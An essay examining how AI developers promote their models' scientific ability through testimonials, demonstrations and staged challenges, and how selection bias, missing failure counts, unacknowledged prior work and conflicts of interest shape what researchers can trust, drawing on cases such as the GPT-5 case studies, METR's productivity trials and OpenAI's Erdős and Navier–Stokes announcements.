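# How AI companies promote their models' scientific ability, and what it does to researchers' trust and use

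## What AI companies want from scientists, and what scientists need to know

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They promote those models partly through science, by publishing praise from researchers, announcing research problems that a model has solved, and reporting scores from public tests and contests. The mathematician Terence Tao has taken part in this publicity and protested against it. In spring 2026 he appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI, Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. In September he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, signed a declaration against the way AI companies use their subject. Tao (2026) posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

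The signatories acknowledged that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. The results that companies announce are often true, so whether a result is true matters less to a researcher than who arranged the test, how many attempts failed, who checked the answer, and whether success on that problem is relevant to the researcher's own work.

### Kinds of evidence and kinds of trust

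A *testimonial* is a scientist's public account of how a model helped, which the company selling the model publishes or spreads. For example, OpenAI's article *Terence Tao* (2026) reports Tao's remark at a conference that AI now "saves more time than it wastes" in mathematics and theoretical physics. A *demonstration* is a result that a developer produces with its own model and announces as evidence of the model's ability. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. A *staged challenge* is a test or contest set up so that its outcome will be public. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, served as one in 2025, when OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal scores on its problems.

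An *independent assessment* is a test in which people with no stake in the developer choose the problems, set the conditions, grade the answers and decide whether to publish the results. If the company controls publication, it can release the good scores and withhold the rest, even if it set none of the questions. Outside mathematicians may also check the proof in a company's demonstration. Their check establishes whether the proof is correct, but the demonstration is still not an independent assessment of the model, because the company chose the problem and the timing.

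Researchers' reactions also differ in kind. *Trust in the tool* means being willing to rely on a model's output for a given task, and it varies with the task. In OpenAI's article, Tao hands over literature searches, plots and routine calculations, but regards the models as assistants and not as peers. *Trust in the developer* means being willing to believe what a company says and to work with it. It can fall while trust in the tool rises, because some worries arise only when the tool is capable. In September 2026, for example, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted a warning from Tao that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, so researchers may stop sharing promising directions.

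*Adoption* is what researchers use in their work, whatever they think of it. *It is there, and you need it, so why do you not use it?* (2024), an interview study about AI software in the natural sciences, describes how one practitioner's team gave talks about what its software did, but scientists took little notice. When the team ran the software on data that people were already working with, the scientists asked why they had never heard of it. Another interviewee did not want to spend time learning a program without knowing whether it was good enough for the job at hand. A few interviews cannot establish how common such cases are, but they suggest that a general advertisement of ability leaves out what working scientists most want to know, which is what the tool would do for them.

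### Why companies court scientists

Scientists are customers of AI companies, and other customers listen to them. Since 2023 OpenAI has run a Forum for experts from many disciplines, which it says has enabled dialogues among Nobel laureates, Turing Award winners and more than 10,000 other experts. OpenAI's chief marketing officer used a Forum session to discuss the company's Super Bowl advertisement. The Forum also carries OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recording posted in March 2026 of Tao in conversation with the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen. OpenAI therefore uses the Forum for both consultation and promotion, and a scientist who accepts an invitation may be contributing to both.

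Companies also want scientists as staff and partners. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, Jarod Alper, Michael Barany, Alain Chavarri Villarello and colleagues acknowledge that industry has offered mathematicians lucrative jobs, money, computing resources and interesting work while universities are short of funds and academic posts are insecure. A famous result helps companies recruit, because able people like to work where such results are produced.

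Policymakers are another audience for these claims. Alper and colleagues urge them to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases, and point to the industry's "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do. Companies presumably also want to impress investors, who can understand that a model solved a famous problem without reading the proof. Companies do not usually state this motive, so it remains an inference, though a reasonable one.

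### Why mathematics became the showcase

A mathematical proof is easier to judge conclusively than an essay or a business plan, because it is either valid or not, and a computer can often determine which. A *formal proof* is written precisely enough for a program such as Lean to check every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the writer first defines "even" as twice some whole number. The two numbers are then 2a and 2b, their sum is 2(a + b), and the program checks that each line follows from the one before. It does not check that the definition is right, so if the writer had defined "even" wrongly, the program would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Alper and colleagues are referring to this gap when they say that the difficulty of formalization lies in translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one.

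Automatic checking is also useful in training. A developer can generate vast numbers of problems, let a model attempt them, and have a program mark the attempts, which gives the model what the *Leiden Declaration* describes as an effectively unlimited source of feedback. Companies would therefore have a reason to work on mathematics even without the publicity. Howlett also describes a race among them to solve the highest-profile open problems to show what their models can do.

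Publicity about success in mathematics is most valuable if that success is a sign of wider ability. A law firm or a biology laboratory doesn't need a system that wins olympiad medals, but it may well want one that reasons well about anything. In 2025, OpenAI stressed that its olympiad score came from a general system, not one built only for mathematics. The commentary *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* includes the complaint that the company seemed to be squeezing this point into every tweet.

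The *Leiden Declaration* says the rationale for this training strategy often rests on "a further assumption", that theorem proving leads to general reasoning. It also warns that press releases and blog posts tend to exaggerate the role of automated tools and understate the human work behind them, which misleadingly turns particular mathematical tasks into a measure of a commercial product's general reasoning ability.

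Jim Portegies, the Eindhoven mathematician who convened the declaration's working group, was blunter in Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*. He said companies like to suggest that a model that can solve mathematical problems can solve everything. He called this exaggerated and said the models' limitations are greater outside mathematics. That last claim is an informed opinion, not a measurement, and opinions about what models cannot do have often proved wrong. His objection to generalizing from mathematics is stronger, because only tests in fields like law or biology can establish how a model performs there.

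### Why researchers must take so much on trust

Scientists have always depended on other people's reports. Shapin (1984), a historian of science, studied how Robert Boyle won acceptance for his experiments on air around 1660, and found that much depended on sharing the experience with people who weren't there. A determined reader of Boyle could at least try to build the apparatus, but readers of an AI company's announcement often can't try to reproduce the result because it came from an *internal model*, which the developer uses but has not released.

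OpenAI obtained its Navier–Stokes result with an unreleased model, as Willison (2026) notes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Mathematicians could read the proof, but they could not test the model on other problems. By the company's own account, part of which appears in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), it had been training the model since 28 August and was still training it when it announced the result on 8 September. Companies can also take a long time to publish their methods. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, as Scientific American reports.

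Checking takes time even when the full text is available. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen described reading one of OpenAI's AI-generated proofs in his own specialism. The text dwelt on routine preliminaries, then introduced what he considers the technical crux deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. He wrote that this would make him suspicious if the author were human. A Lean proof existed, but for Yuen it "doesn't give me any understanding". Lean, a proof-checking program, can confirm that the theorem is correct, but a specialist still has to work out what is new in the argument and whether the idea is useful elsewhere.

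Any one result has few such specialists. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) uses the term *core-set* for the scientists deeply involved in work that bears directly on a disputed question, and puts its size at perhaps a dozen people. Nearly everyone else reading about a result, including most professional mathematicians, is an outsider to it. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks outsiders err in a predictable direction, because the further people are from the work, the more decisively right or wrong it looks to them. In science as in love, he told Physics Today in *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), "distance lends enchantment." A research chemist reading about a proof in fluid dynamics is about as far from the work as the general public.

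### What an announcement can leave out

The *denominator* of a published success is the total number of attempts behind it, including failures. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI released ten proofs of research problems, with Lean versions, and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison called this a decent level of transparency but pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. That number doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct, but it does affect what a researcher should expect to spend. If OpenAI tried only those ten problems, a researcher with a similar one might budget $2,000 and expect success. If it tried 200 at the same cost each, the model failed 95% of the time, and the average cost per solved problem was about $40,000.

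*Contamination* is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. A model trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer yet fail on a slightly different question, so its score overstates its ability. In January 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) covered a dispute over possible contamination involving FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had paid for the collection and could see much of it. Access does not prove contamination, because a company can keep test problems out of its training data. But outsiders cannot inspect that data, so to judge the model's score they have to decide whether they believe the company.

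### Experiments and displays

*Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (Collins, 1988) describes a similar predicament in a quite different industry and distinguishes experiments from public displays. The outcome of an experiment is open, and specialists judge it, often arguing at length over whether the experimenters did the work properly. Organisers arrange a display to convince onlookers and have good reason to expect it to succeed. The onlookers see the success without the specialists' arguments.

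His case was a train crash that Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board staged on 17 July 1984. The board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in strong containers called flasks, and many people feared an accident. According to the magazine Discover, it had already dropped, burned and crashed flasks in front of the public without convincing people that they were safe. So it sent a train, which the National Railway Museum puts at 239 tons, into a flask at 100 miles an hour. More than 300 invited reporters and photographers watched, seven television crews filmed, and the flask held. The board's chairman, Walter Marshall, told the cameras that people who remained unconvinced were "not going to be convinced by anything", a remark that opens *Crash!*, Collins and Pinch's (2002) later account of the case.

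By the engineers' measurements, the crash was a much gentler test than the nine-metre drop that the regulations already allowed as proof of strength, although to a television viewer it looked like the worst thing that could happen to a flask. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) reports that the collision threw the flask some 55 metres and that the outcome was broadly what the engineers had predicted. The flask lost at most about half a litre of water. The peak force on it was 29 meganewtons, compared with 75 in the drop test. The board had put a full-size flask through that drop four months before the crash.

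The board had not cheated, as the crash was one part of a four-year programme of scale models, calculations and drop tests. Tso and colleagues think the programme as a whole supported the safety case, though they are not quite neutral, because Tso's employer, the engineering firm Arup, had worked on it. Unlike the specialists, people who saw only the film could not tell how this collision compared with other accidents, or how a flask would behave in a fire or under water, both of which the regulations also covered. Sociologists have since found the same mixture of purposes in testing generally, and *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) lists "a marketing device" among the routine uses of tests.

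Solved mathematical problems give AI companies an advantage that the board did not have with its train crash. The board could not repeat the crash, but specialists can take as long as they like to check a published proof. The core-set can therefore scrutinise the proof in the ordinary way as evidence about the theorem. The claim about the model is still a display, because the company knew the outcome before the public heard of any attempt and could have kept quiet about a failure. Someone who verifies every line of the proof learns that the theorem is true, but very little about how the same model would do on the next problem.

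## Testimonials from scientists

A scientist who has tried a model on a problem from their ordinary work can tell colleagues in the same field whether it helped, information that a published proof leaves out. Those colleagues have good reason to listen, because the scientist understands the problem and has a reputation to lose. But they mostly hear from scientists the model helped.

### How a testimonial is made

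Scientists who give testimonials sometimes get early or free access to the model from the company, as the biologists who first tried Google's AI co-scientist did, but an ordinary account is enough. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026), Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who studies optimization, started using ChatGPT out of curiosity in 2023, and by 2025 it could generate a publishable result for him.

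Most sessions with a chatbot presumably end in a corrected line of code, a useful reference or nothing at all, and few people write about those. When a scientist has a notable success, the company can turn it into an article, a talk or a video, which colleagues then pass on. OpenAI published Ryu's story in February 2026 on OpenAI Academy, its site for teaching people to use its products.

OpenAI also posted an article about Terence Tao on its Academy site on 6 March 2026, under the line "How Tao came to trust AI as an assistant in mathematical research". Four days later it ran nearly the same text on its Forum, signed by Chris Nicholson. The Academy version opens with Tao using ChatGPT to make images and code for his research, but the Forum version never mentions ChatGPT. Tao's remark that AI now saves more time than it wastes was about current models in general. In the Academy version, it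 comes a few sentences after ChatGPT is named, so readers could easily take it as a recommendation of that product.

*AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier and Rafi, 2026) reports that about 40 leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in August 2026 to discuss the future of their profession. The meeting was off the record, so although participants could take their impressions home, their colleagues could not examine what had prompted them. Company events like this don't reliably produce praise, either. Schneier and Rafi guess, from what mathematicians were publishing at the time, that the mood was mostly glum.

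### The GPT-5 case studies

On 20 November 2025 OpenAI released *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short case studies by scientists who used the model. In each, GPT-5 contributed a step to research in mathematics, physics, astronomy, computer science, biology or materials science. The paper states that many scientists remain unaware of what frontier AI can do, and it offers the contributors' exchanges with GPT-5 as examples to follow. It includes four new results in mathematics, which the human authors checked.

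Fourteen people wrote the paper, and seven of them list OpenAI as an affiliation. One of those seven is Kevin Weil, who heads the company's science team and also wrote the announcement. The other seven come from universities and laboratories such as Oxford, Columbia and Lawrence Livermore. They include Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at the Collège de France and Cambridge.

In OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025), Weil picked out three cases. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz and his colleagues had spent months trying to explain a change in human immune cells. GPT-5 identified a likely mechanism within minutes from an unpublished chart and suggested an experiment that confirmed it. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke were stuck on the last step of a decades-old problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős until GPT-5 contributed an idea about how one odd number breaks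 the pattern. Sébastien Bubeck and Christian Coester were testing a decision-making method used in robotics, and GPT-5 found a new example where it fails.

Weil called the cases "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample", but did not say who had curated them. He also acknowledged that GPT-5 can invent citations, mechanisms and plausible-looking proofs, miss subtleties that a specialist would catch, and pursue an unproductive line of reasoning until someone corrects it.

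The paper gives examples of such failures, several of which the technology news site The Decoder describes. For a coding problem, GPT-5 derived a bound that had been published three years earlier, and it named the source only when prompted. It presented partial solutions as nearly complete. Several of its proofs failed detailed review because they skipped cases or cited theorems incorrectly. In immunology, some of the relevant work was already online as preprints, so GPT-5 may have been trained on it, which makes it hard to tell whether the model's ideas were new.

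These admissions make the collection more useful than a page of endorsements. But OpenAI describes the cases it included as ones in which GPT-5 was useful in the end, so readers learn what can go wrong on the way to a success. A scientist who tried the model and got nothing would have had no case study to contribute, and readers can't tell from the collection how many such scientists there were.

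The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* reports that Weil later said most of the scientists in the case studies had approached OpenAI themselves. If so, that is a fair answer to the suspicion that the company recruited them. But scientists who write to a company about their research with its model are likely to have good news, and this self-selection would bias the sample toward positive accounts before OpenAI had curated anything.

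In the same interview, Weil predicted that within a year, any scientist not using AI heavily would be missing a chance to think better and faster. The case studies cannot support this forecast about scientists in general, since they come from experts who were unusually interested in the model and had unusual success with it.

### What one success is worth

A simple calculation shows how much selection can matter. Suppose 10% of a good research tool's users have a notable success with it, and 1% of a poor tool's users do. Each tool has 500 users, who succeed or fail independently, and each company publishes one success if it has one.

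The chance that all 500 users of the good tool fail is 0.9^500, which is far less than one in a billion. For the poor tool, it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so its maker has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one success. Both companies will almost certainly have a true and impressive story to publish, and a reader who sees one of those stories learns almost nothing about whether the good tool or the poor one produced it.

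Now suppose the reader picks one user at random, and this user reports a notable success. The chance of this was 10% if the tool was good and 1% if it was poor, so the report favours the good tool by ten to one. The two stories might be identical word for word, and differ in value as evidence only because of how the reader came to hear them.

| Number of users | Chance that the good tool has a success to publish | Chance that the poor tool has one | How far one published success favours the good tool |
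|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10 to 1 |
| 5 | 41% | 4.9% | 8.4 to 1 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39.5% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 500 | almost 100% | 99.3% | 1.007 to 1 |

A company can restore much of the lost information by publishing the number of users. A single success is stronger evidence that a tool works when five people have tried it than when 500 have. If the company also reports the number of successes, most readers will be able to tell a good tool, with about 50, from a poor one, with about five.

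Real figures of this kind are scarce and rough. OpenAI introduced Ryu as one of more than a million people who use ChatGPT each week for advanced topics in science and mathematics. Many of them may be students or curious amateurs, so the figure can't be used to work out how often researchers succeed, but it gives a sense of scale. If one in 100,000 of those users got a publishable result, OpenAI would still have ten stories to choose from.

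The calculation is limited by its assumption that the poor tool could have produced the same success. If a poor tool could do so for only one user in a million, 500 users would have about a 0.05% chance of producing it between them, and a single true story would be strong evidence for the good tool. So the more remarkable the success, the more a testimonial shows about the best a model can do, but it does not show how often the model does it. Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, makes this point in *Large Language Models in Math*. He admires several of the published AI solutions to important problems, but thinks such examples obscure the fact that "the base rate of success is quite low" on problems that people have reason to believe are hard.

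### Whether users can judge their own gains

Even a randomly chosen user might be wrong about how much a tool helped. The best-known evidence comes from a randomised trial in software development, run in the first half of 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks in large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI tools.

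Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The programmers were experienced, had just done the work and had no product to sell, but on average they were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

METR no longer estimates that AI slows programmers down. It began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) estimated that the returning programmers were 18% faster with AI, although the data were compatible with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. It estimated that the new programmers were 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower.

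METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial had lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one admitted to avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. This loss of enthusiasts biased the trial in the opposite direction from a testimonial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. In its February progress report, METR (2026) concluded that recent models speed programmers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

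The 2025 slowdown therefore does not establish that present tools slow programmers down. The finding about self-assessment is more likely to still hold, because a better tool does not obviously make its users better at estimating how long they would have taken without it. But that finding rests on 16 programmers, and METR knows of no other study that has compared people's estimates with measurements of the same people on the same scale. Whether mathematicians or biologists misjudge their gains to a similar degree is unknown.

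Time saved is also an imperfect guide to value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers about value put the work at only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been worth without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand. The dashboard isn't very important to the project, and the researcher might not have built it without AI.

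Some evidence suggests that even the estimates of value were too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The survey also had a selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

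Many testimonials are about saving time. Gowers, for example, reported in the GPT-5 collection that the model proved things in seconds that would have taken him an hour or more. How much this speeds up research overall depends on how much of a mathematician's month goes to such work. Pixton, who uses language models fairly often, estimated in August 2026 that they were speeding up his research by no more than about 15%. The models save him time on code, diagrams and literature searches, but those jobs never took up much of his time. If they accounted for a tenth of it, doing them instantly would raise his output by 11% at most. His progress is limited by his own understanding of the mathematics, which depends mainly on how long he has spent thinking about it.

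Pixton finds the models good at catching simple mistakes in his thinking but poor at explaining other people's papers. He once asked a model to prove a statement by a method he suggested, and it returned a four-step argument. The first step contained a small observation he had missed. The other three relied on believable claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications, and he spent days trying to repair them before replacing them with his own argument. He writes that he would have done better to take the observation and ignore the rest.

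His 15% is another self-estimate, and METR's trial is a reason to treat it with caution. He also warns that mathematicians work very differently from one another. Many of his own problems ask for a good formula or description, which he thinks suits the models less well than proving or disproving a statement. But he described his whole practice, including failures and wasted days, and published the account on his own university page. It is therefore better evidence of what a similar mathematician should expect than a company's success story.

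### What a detailed account can teach

Defenders of testimonials can reply that they are meant to show researchers how to use a model, not to measure its ability. A detailed account from one physicist might help another decide what to type, which they could not learn from the 92% that OpenAI reports its GPT-5.2 model scored on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions.

The GPT-5 collection contains much practical advice. In one case the model failed to solve an equation about black holes, then succeeded after the researcher gave it an easier problem of the same type. Unutmaz gave the model plots of cell populations and asked it to summarise the results, interpret the responses to different doses, propose mechanisms and suggest follow-up experiments. When GPT-5 answered too quickly, researchers asked for more rigorous reasoning, which often produced a better answer. The Decoder compares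 the most successful prompts to instructions for a graduate student.

This is a good reply, because someone who wants to learn a technique does not need a representative sample. If the model is generally available, a physicist can read about the easier warm-up problem and try it the same day, with little effort and without trusting OpenAI. Pixton's account is useful in the same way, and it also includes advice on when to stop reading.

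A single case cannot show that the technique made the difference. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so GPT-5 might have solved the black-hole equation on a second attempt with no warm-up. To find out, someone would have to run the problem many times both ways. The user's expertise also matters. Gowers already knew that the problems he set were solvable, and he could recognise a bad proof. Copying his prompts would not give a beginner his ability to check the answers.

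### Terence Tao and OpenAI

Tao had dealings with OpenAI well before the publicity of 2026. In September 2024 he tested one of the company's models on difficult mathematics and said that working with it was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". By that autumn he had also taken part in an OpenAI Forum event. In its summary of the discussion, OpenAI reported his view that AI is valuable because it helps people solve problems, not because it replaces them.

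Terence Tao's opinion of the models rose as they improved. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says ChatGPT saved him hours solving a math problem* describes how he used ChatGPT to write code, spot errors and choose parameters, and reports his doubt that language models could make fundamental breakthroughs alone. Early in 2026 he estimated that existing tools could solve only one or two per cent of open problems with minimal human help. He also warned against reading too much into the age of a problem that AI had solved, since it may have stayed open for 50 years because hardly anyone had worked on it.

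In March 2026, the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics at UCLA, Tao's university, held a conference on AI in mathematics and theoretical physics, where Tao said that current models were "ready for primetime". His recorded conversation with Mark Chen, which OpenAI posted on its Forum, is from the same month, and the promotional video is from that spring. OpenAI's written account of his remarks kept several of his reservations, including that AI can produce polished arguments with a hidden weak step. He recommended formal verification as the remedy.

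On 7 September, Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) about new work on the equations of fluid flow by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had relied heavily on AI. He called the work exciting and expected to study it further with "some combination of a blackboard and modern AI tools". He also wrote that solving such problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematical understanding.

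Two days later, in a comment under the same post, Tao looked back with mixed feelings on "that infamous advertisement", Howlett reports. He wrote that the situation had become markedly worse, with companies increasingly racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

As Howlett reports the comment, Tao did not take back what he had said about the tool. In March he had said that current models were worth a mathematician's time. In September he still planned to use them, and his complaint was about what the companies were doing and why. It would be a mistake to quote his March remarks as vouching for OpenAI's character, or his September remarks as evidence that its models don't work. A promotional video makes the first mistake easy because viewers see a famous mathematician and a company's name together on the screen.

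Tao has since acted on the distinction by continuing to work with AI while trying to make his colleagues less dependent on the companies that sell it. In autumn 2026 he demonstrated Open Math OS, a platform that gives mathematicians access to open-source AI models and computing power through a nonprofit he founded. UCLA's *Mathematicians develop their own AI tools amid concerns over commercial models* links the project to worries about how AI companies handle mathematicians' discoveries and data.

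### Conflicts of interest

Tao's collaborations with the AI industry also made him ineligible, he said in a note on his blog, to sign an open letter he supported. In the letter, 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to the society's president about the speed of AI development. The Oxford mathematician Ben Green announced it in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), a guest post published on Tao's blog on 16 September 2026.

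Green expected sceptics to ask whether such warnings were just hype from AI companies, and the restriction made that charge harder to bring by leaving out people who work with them. But it also excluded someone who knew the tools unusually well. Testimonials present the same difficulty, since the scientists with the most experience of a new model may have gained it by working with its maker. Readers who ignored everyone with a connection to a company would miss much of what those people have learned. Disclosing the connection lets readers take it into account when they judge the testimonial.

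Authors' affiliations can be left out when their results are retold. The GPT-5 paper by Bubeck and colleagues lists every author's affiliation on its first page, including OpenAI for Bubeck and both OpenAI and Harvard for Sellke. In OpenAI's announcement, the paragraphs about their successes call both men only "researchers". Each worked with someone from outside the company, and whether the results are correct depends on the mathematics. But a reader of the announcement could easily assume that all three featured successes came from outside customers, when two involved people affiliated with OpenAI.

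Scientists who give testimonials may have interests other than money, such as early access, computing time, a place on a famous paper or the hope of a job. Ken Ono, a number theorist, voiced alarm at an OpenAI model's ability after a problem-setting meeting in Berkeley in 2025 and now works in the industry. He took leave from an endowed chair at the University of Virginia, and his CV lists him as founding mathematician from December 2025 at Axiom Math, which develops AI tools for verifying proofs. Khanh Linh (2026), in *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono*, reports that Ono's former student Carina Hong founded the company.

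In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Ono explains that he had asked himself whether writing 20 more papers for specialists would serve science better than joining the movement. His reason is believable, and it suggests that a scientist can praise AI and take a job in it without anyone having bought the praise, since someone convinced that AI will transform the field has a good reason to work on it. The prospect of a job may also lead a scientist to judge the technology more favorably, and outsiders can seldom tell whether the conviction or the prospect of a job came first.

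Knowing when a scientist made a statement, and who employed them at the time, helps a little in judging it. Ono made his remarks about OpenAI's model months before he joined a different company, so he was not praising his employer's product. His current statements about AI that checks proofs do concern his employer's business, and readers can allow for that.

A scientist's move to an AI company is not necessarily a testimonial for its products. Jacob Tsimerman decided to leave the University of Toronto for OpenAI within about a week of winning a Fields Medal in summer 2026, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. He called AI safety the most important issue of our time, which is a reason to work at a frontier developer regardless of one's opinion of its products.

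## Announcing solved problems as demonstrations

When an AI company announces that its model has solved a research problem, readers can easily conclude that the result is correct, that it is new, that the model did it alone, and that the model sold to customers will do similar work. An announcement may give strong evidence for the first conclusion and almost none for the last.

### Correct but not new

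In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website tracking the open questions Paul Erdős left behind, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder explains that when Bloom lists a problem as open, he means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers involved admitted the mistake.

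Finding an overlooked paper can save a mathematician months of work, and a post that claimed only this would have been accurate. Weil could probably have avoided the error by writing to Bloom first.

OpenAI was more careful with its next big claim about an Erdős problem. On 20 May 2026 it announced, again on X, that a model had disproved a belief about the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Square grids can contain many such pairs because points can be one unit apart along slanted lines as well as along rows and columns. For example, if neighbouring grid points are a fifth of a unit apart, a point three steps across and four steps up from another is exactly one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5². For nearly 80 years mathematicians believed that the best arrangements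 looked roughly like square grids.

This time OpenAI published supporting remarks from outside mathematicians alongside the result. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) names Noga Alon, Melanie Matchett Wood and Bloom himself among them. The Decoder said that month, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that nine outsiders had verified the proof. Even Marcus (2026), whose post *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* is subtitled "Always read the fine print", called the result "clearly impressive".

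Alongside her praise, Wood complains in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not credited very similar ideas that she and her colleagues recognised in the literature. She says this would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew those earlier results. It is hard to tell whether a model "knew" a paper in this sense, since it may have trained on the text without being able to identify the source of an idea. But Wood also says that any mathematician who hasn't been using the latest models should be surprised by what those models can now do.

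### Ten results and a missing decade

OpenAI's next release was a set of ten proofs in summer 2026, and the main complaint about it became missing credit. The proofs came from an internal version of Astra, which the company was developing as its next major model. OpenAI described them in a paper of nearly 250 pages and wrote that the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

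Specialists spent the following days reading the paper, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes what they found in two of the most exciting results. One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 dimensions or more. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI presented the argument as its own. Miller said this was effectively plagiarism, looked systematic and pointed to research misconduct.

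The other result concerns groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine according to fixed rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is "sofic", meaning that simpler, finite structures can approximate it faithfully. Astra's proof shows that at least one group is not sofic. Its key step combines ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

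OpenAI could argue that a new technique is not progress "on the main result" until someone uses it to prove the main result. But Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies group theory at Cambridge, said the two papers show that researchers had not reached a stalemate. If the field had been stuck for ten years, the proof would suggest that Astra can supply an idea that specialists lack. Because the ideas it needed were already published, the proof is better evidence that Astra can find and combine published ideas faster than specialists do. That ability is also valuable, but researchers would use it on different problems.

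OpenAI reworded the claim about the missing decade. A spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to the paper. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas about sofic groups in the paper, and blamed "the big PR machine" for the exaggeration. His explanation is more charitable than Miller's, but they were discussing different proofs, so both could be right. The reports of missing credit do not establish that anyone at OpenAI left it out on purpose. The critics did not dispute that the theorems were true.

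Accounts of the price also differed. Scientific American gave $2,000 as the total cost of the batch, whereas Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it as the upper limit for each problem, which would allow a total ten times as high. Willison also wanted to see the prompts. OpenAI had released the model's reconstruction of how each proof was developed, based on unpublished reasoning. Without the prompts, readers could not tell how much OpenAI's staff had directed Astra.

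### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem of whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed at some point. OpenAI's proof shows that this can happen. The company held a press briefing and said it had certified the proof in Lean. The model was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

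At 11:58 the previous evening, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related results obtained with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. They had worked together privately, using models from both companies. They built on forcing, a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The Navier–Stokes equations include a term for outside forces on the fluid, such as gravity or a propeller, and the method looks for a smooth force that makes the flow blow up. On 15 August Buckmaster and Alpöge succeeded with the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Lean confirmed the proof, but the models' English version was barely readable, so they began rewriting it before publication.

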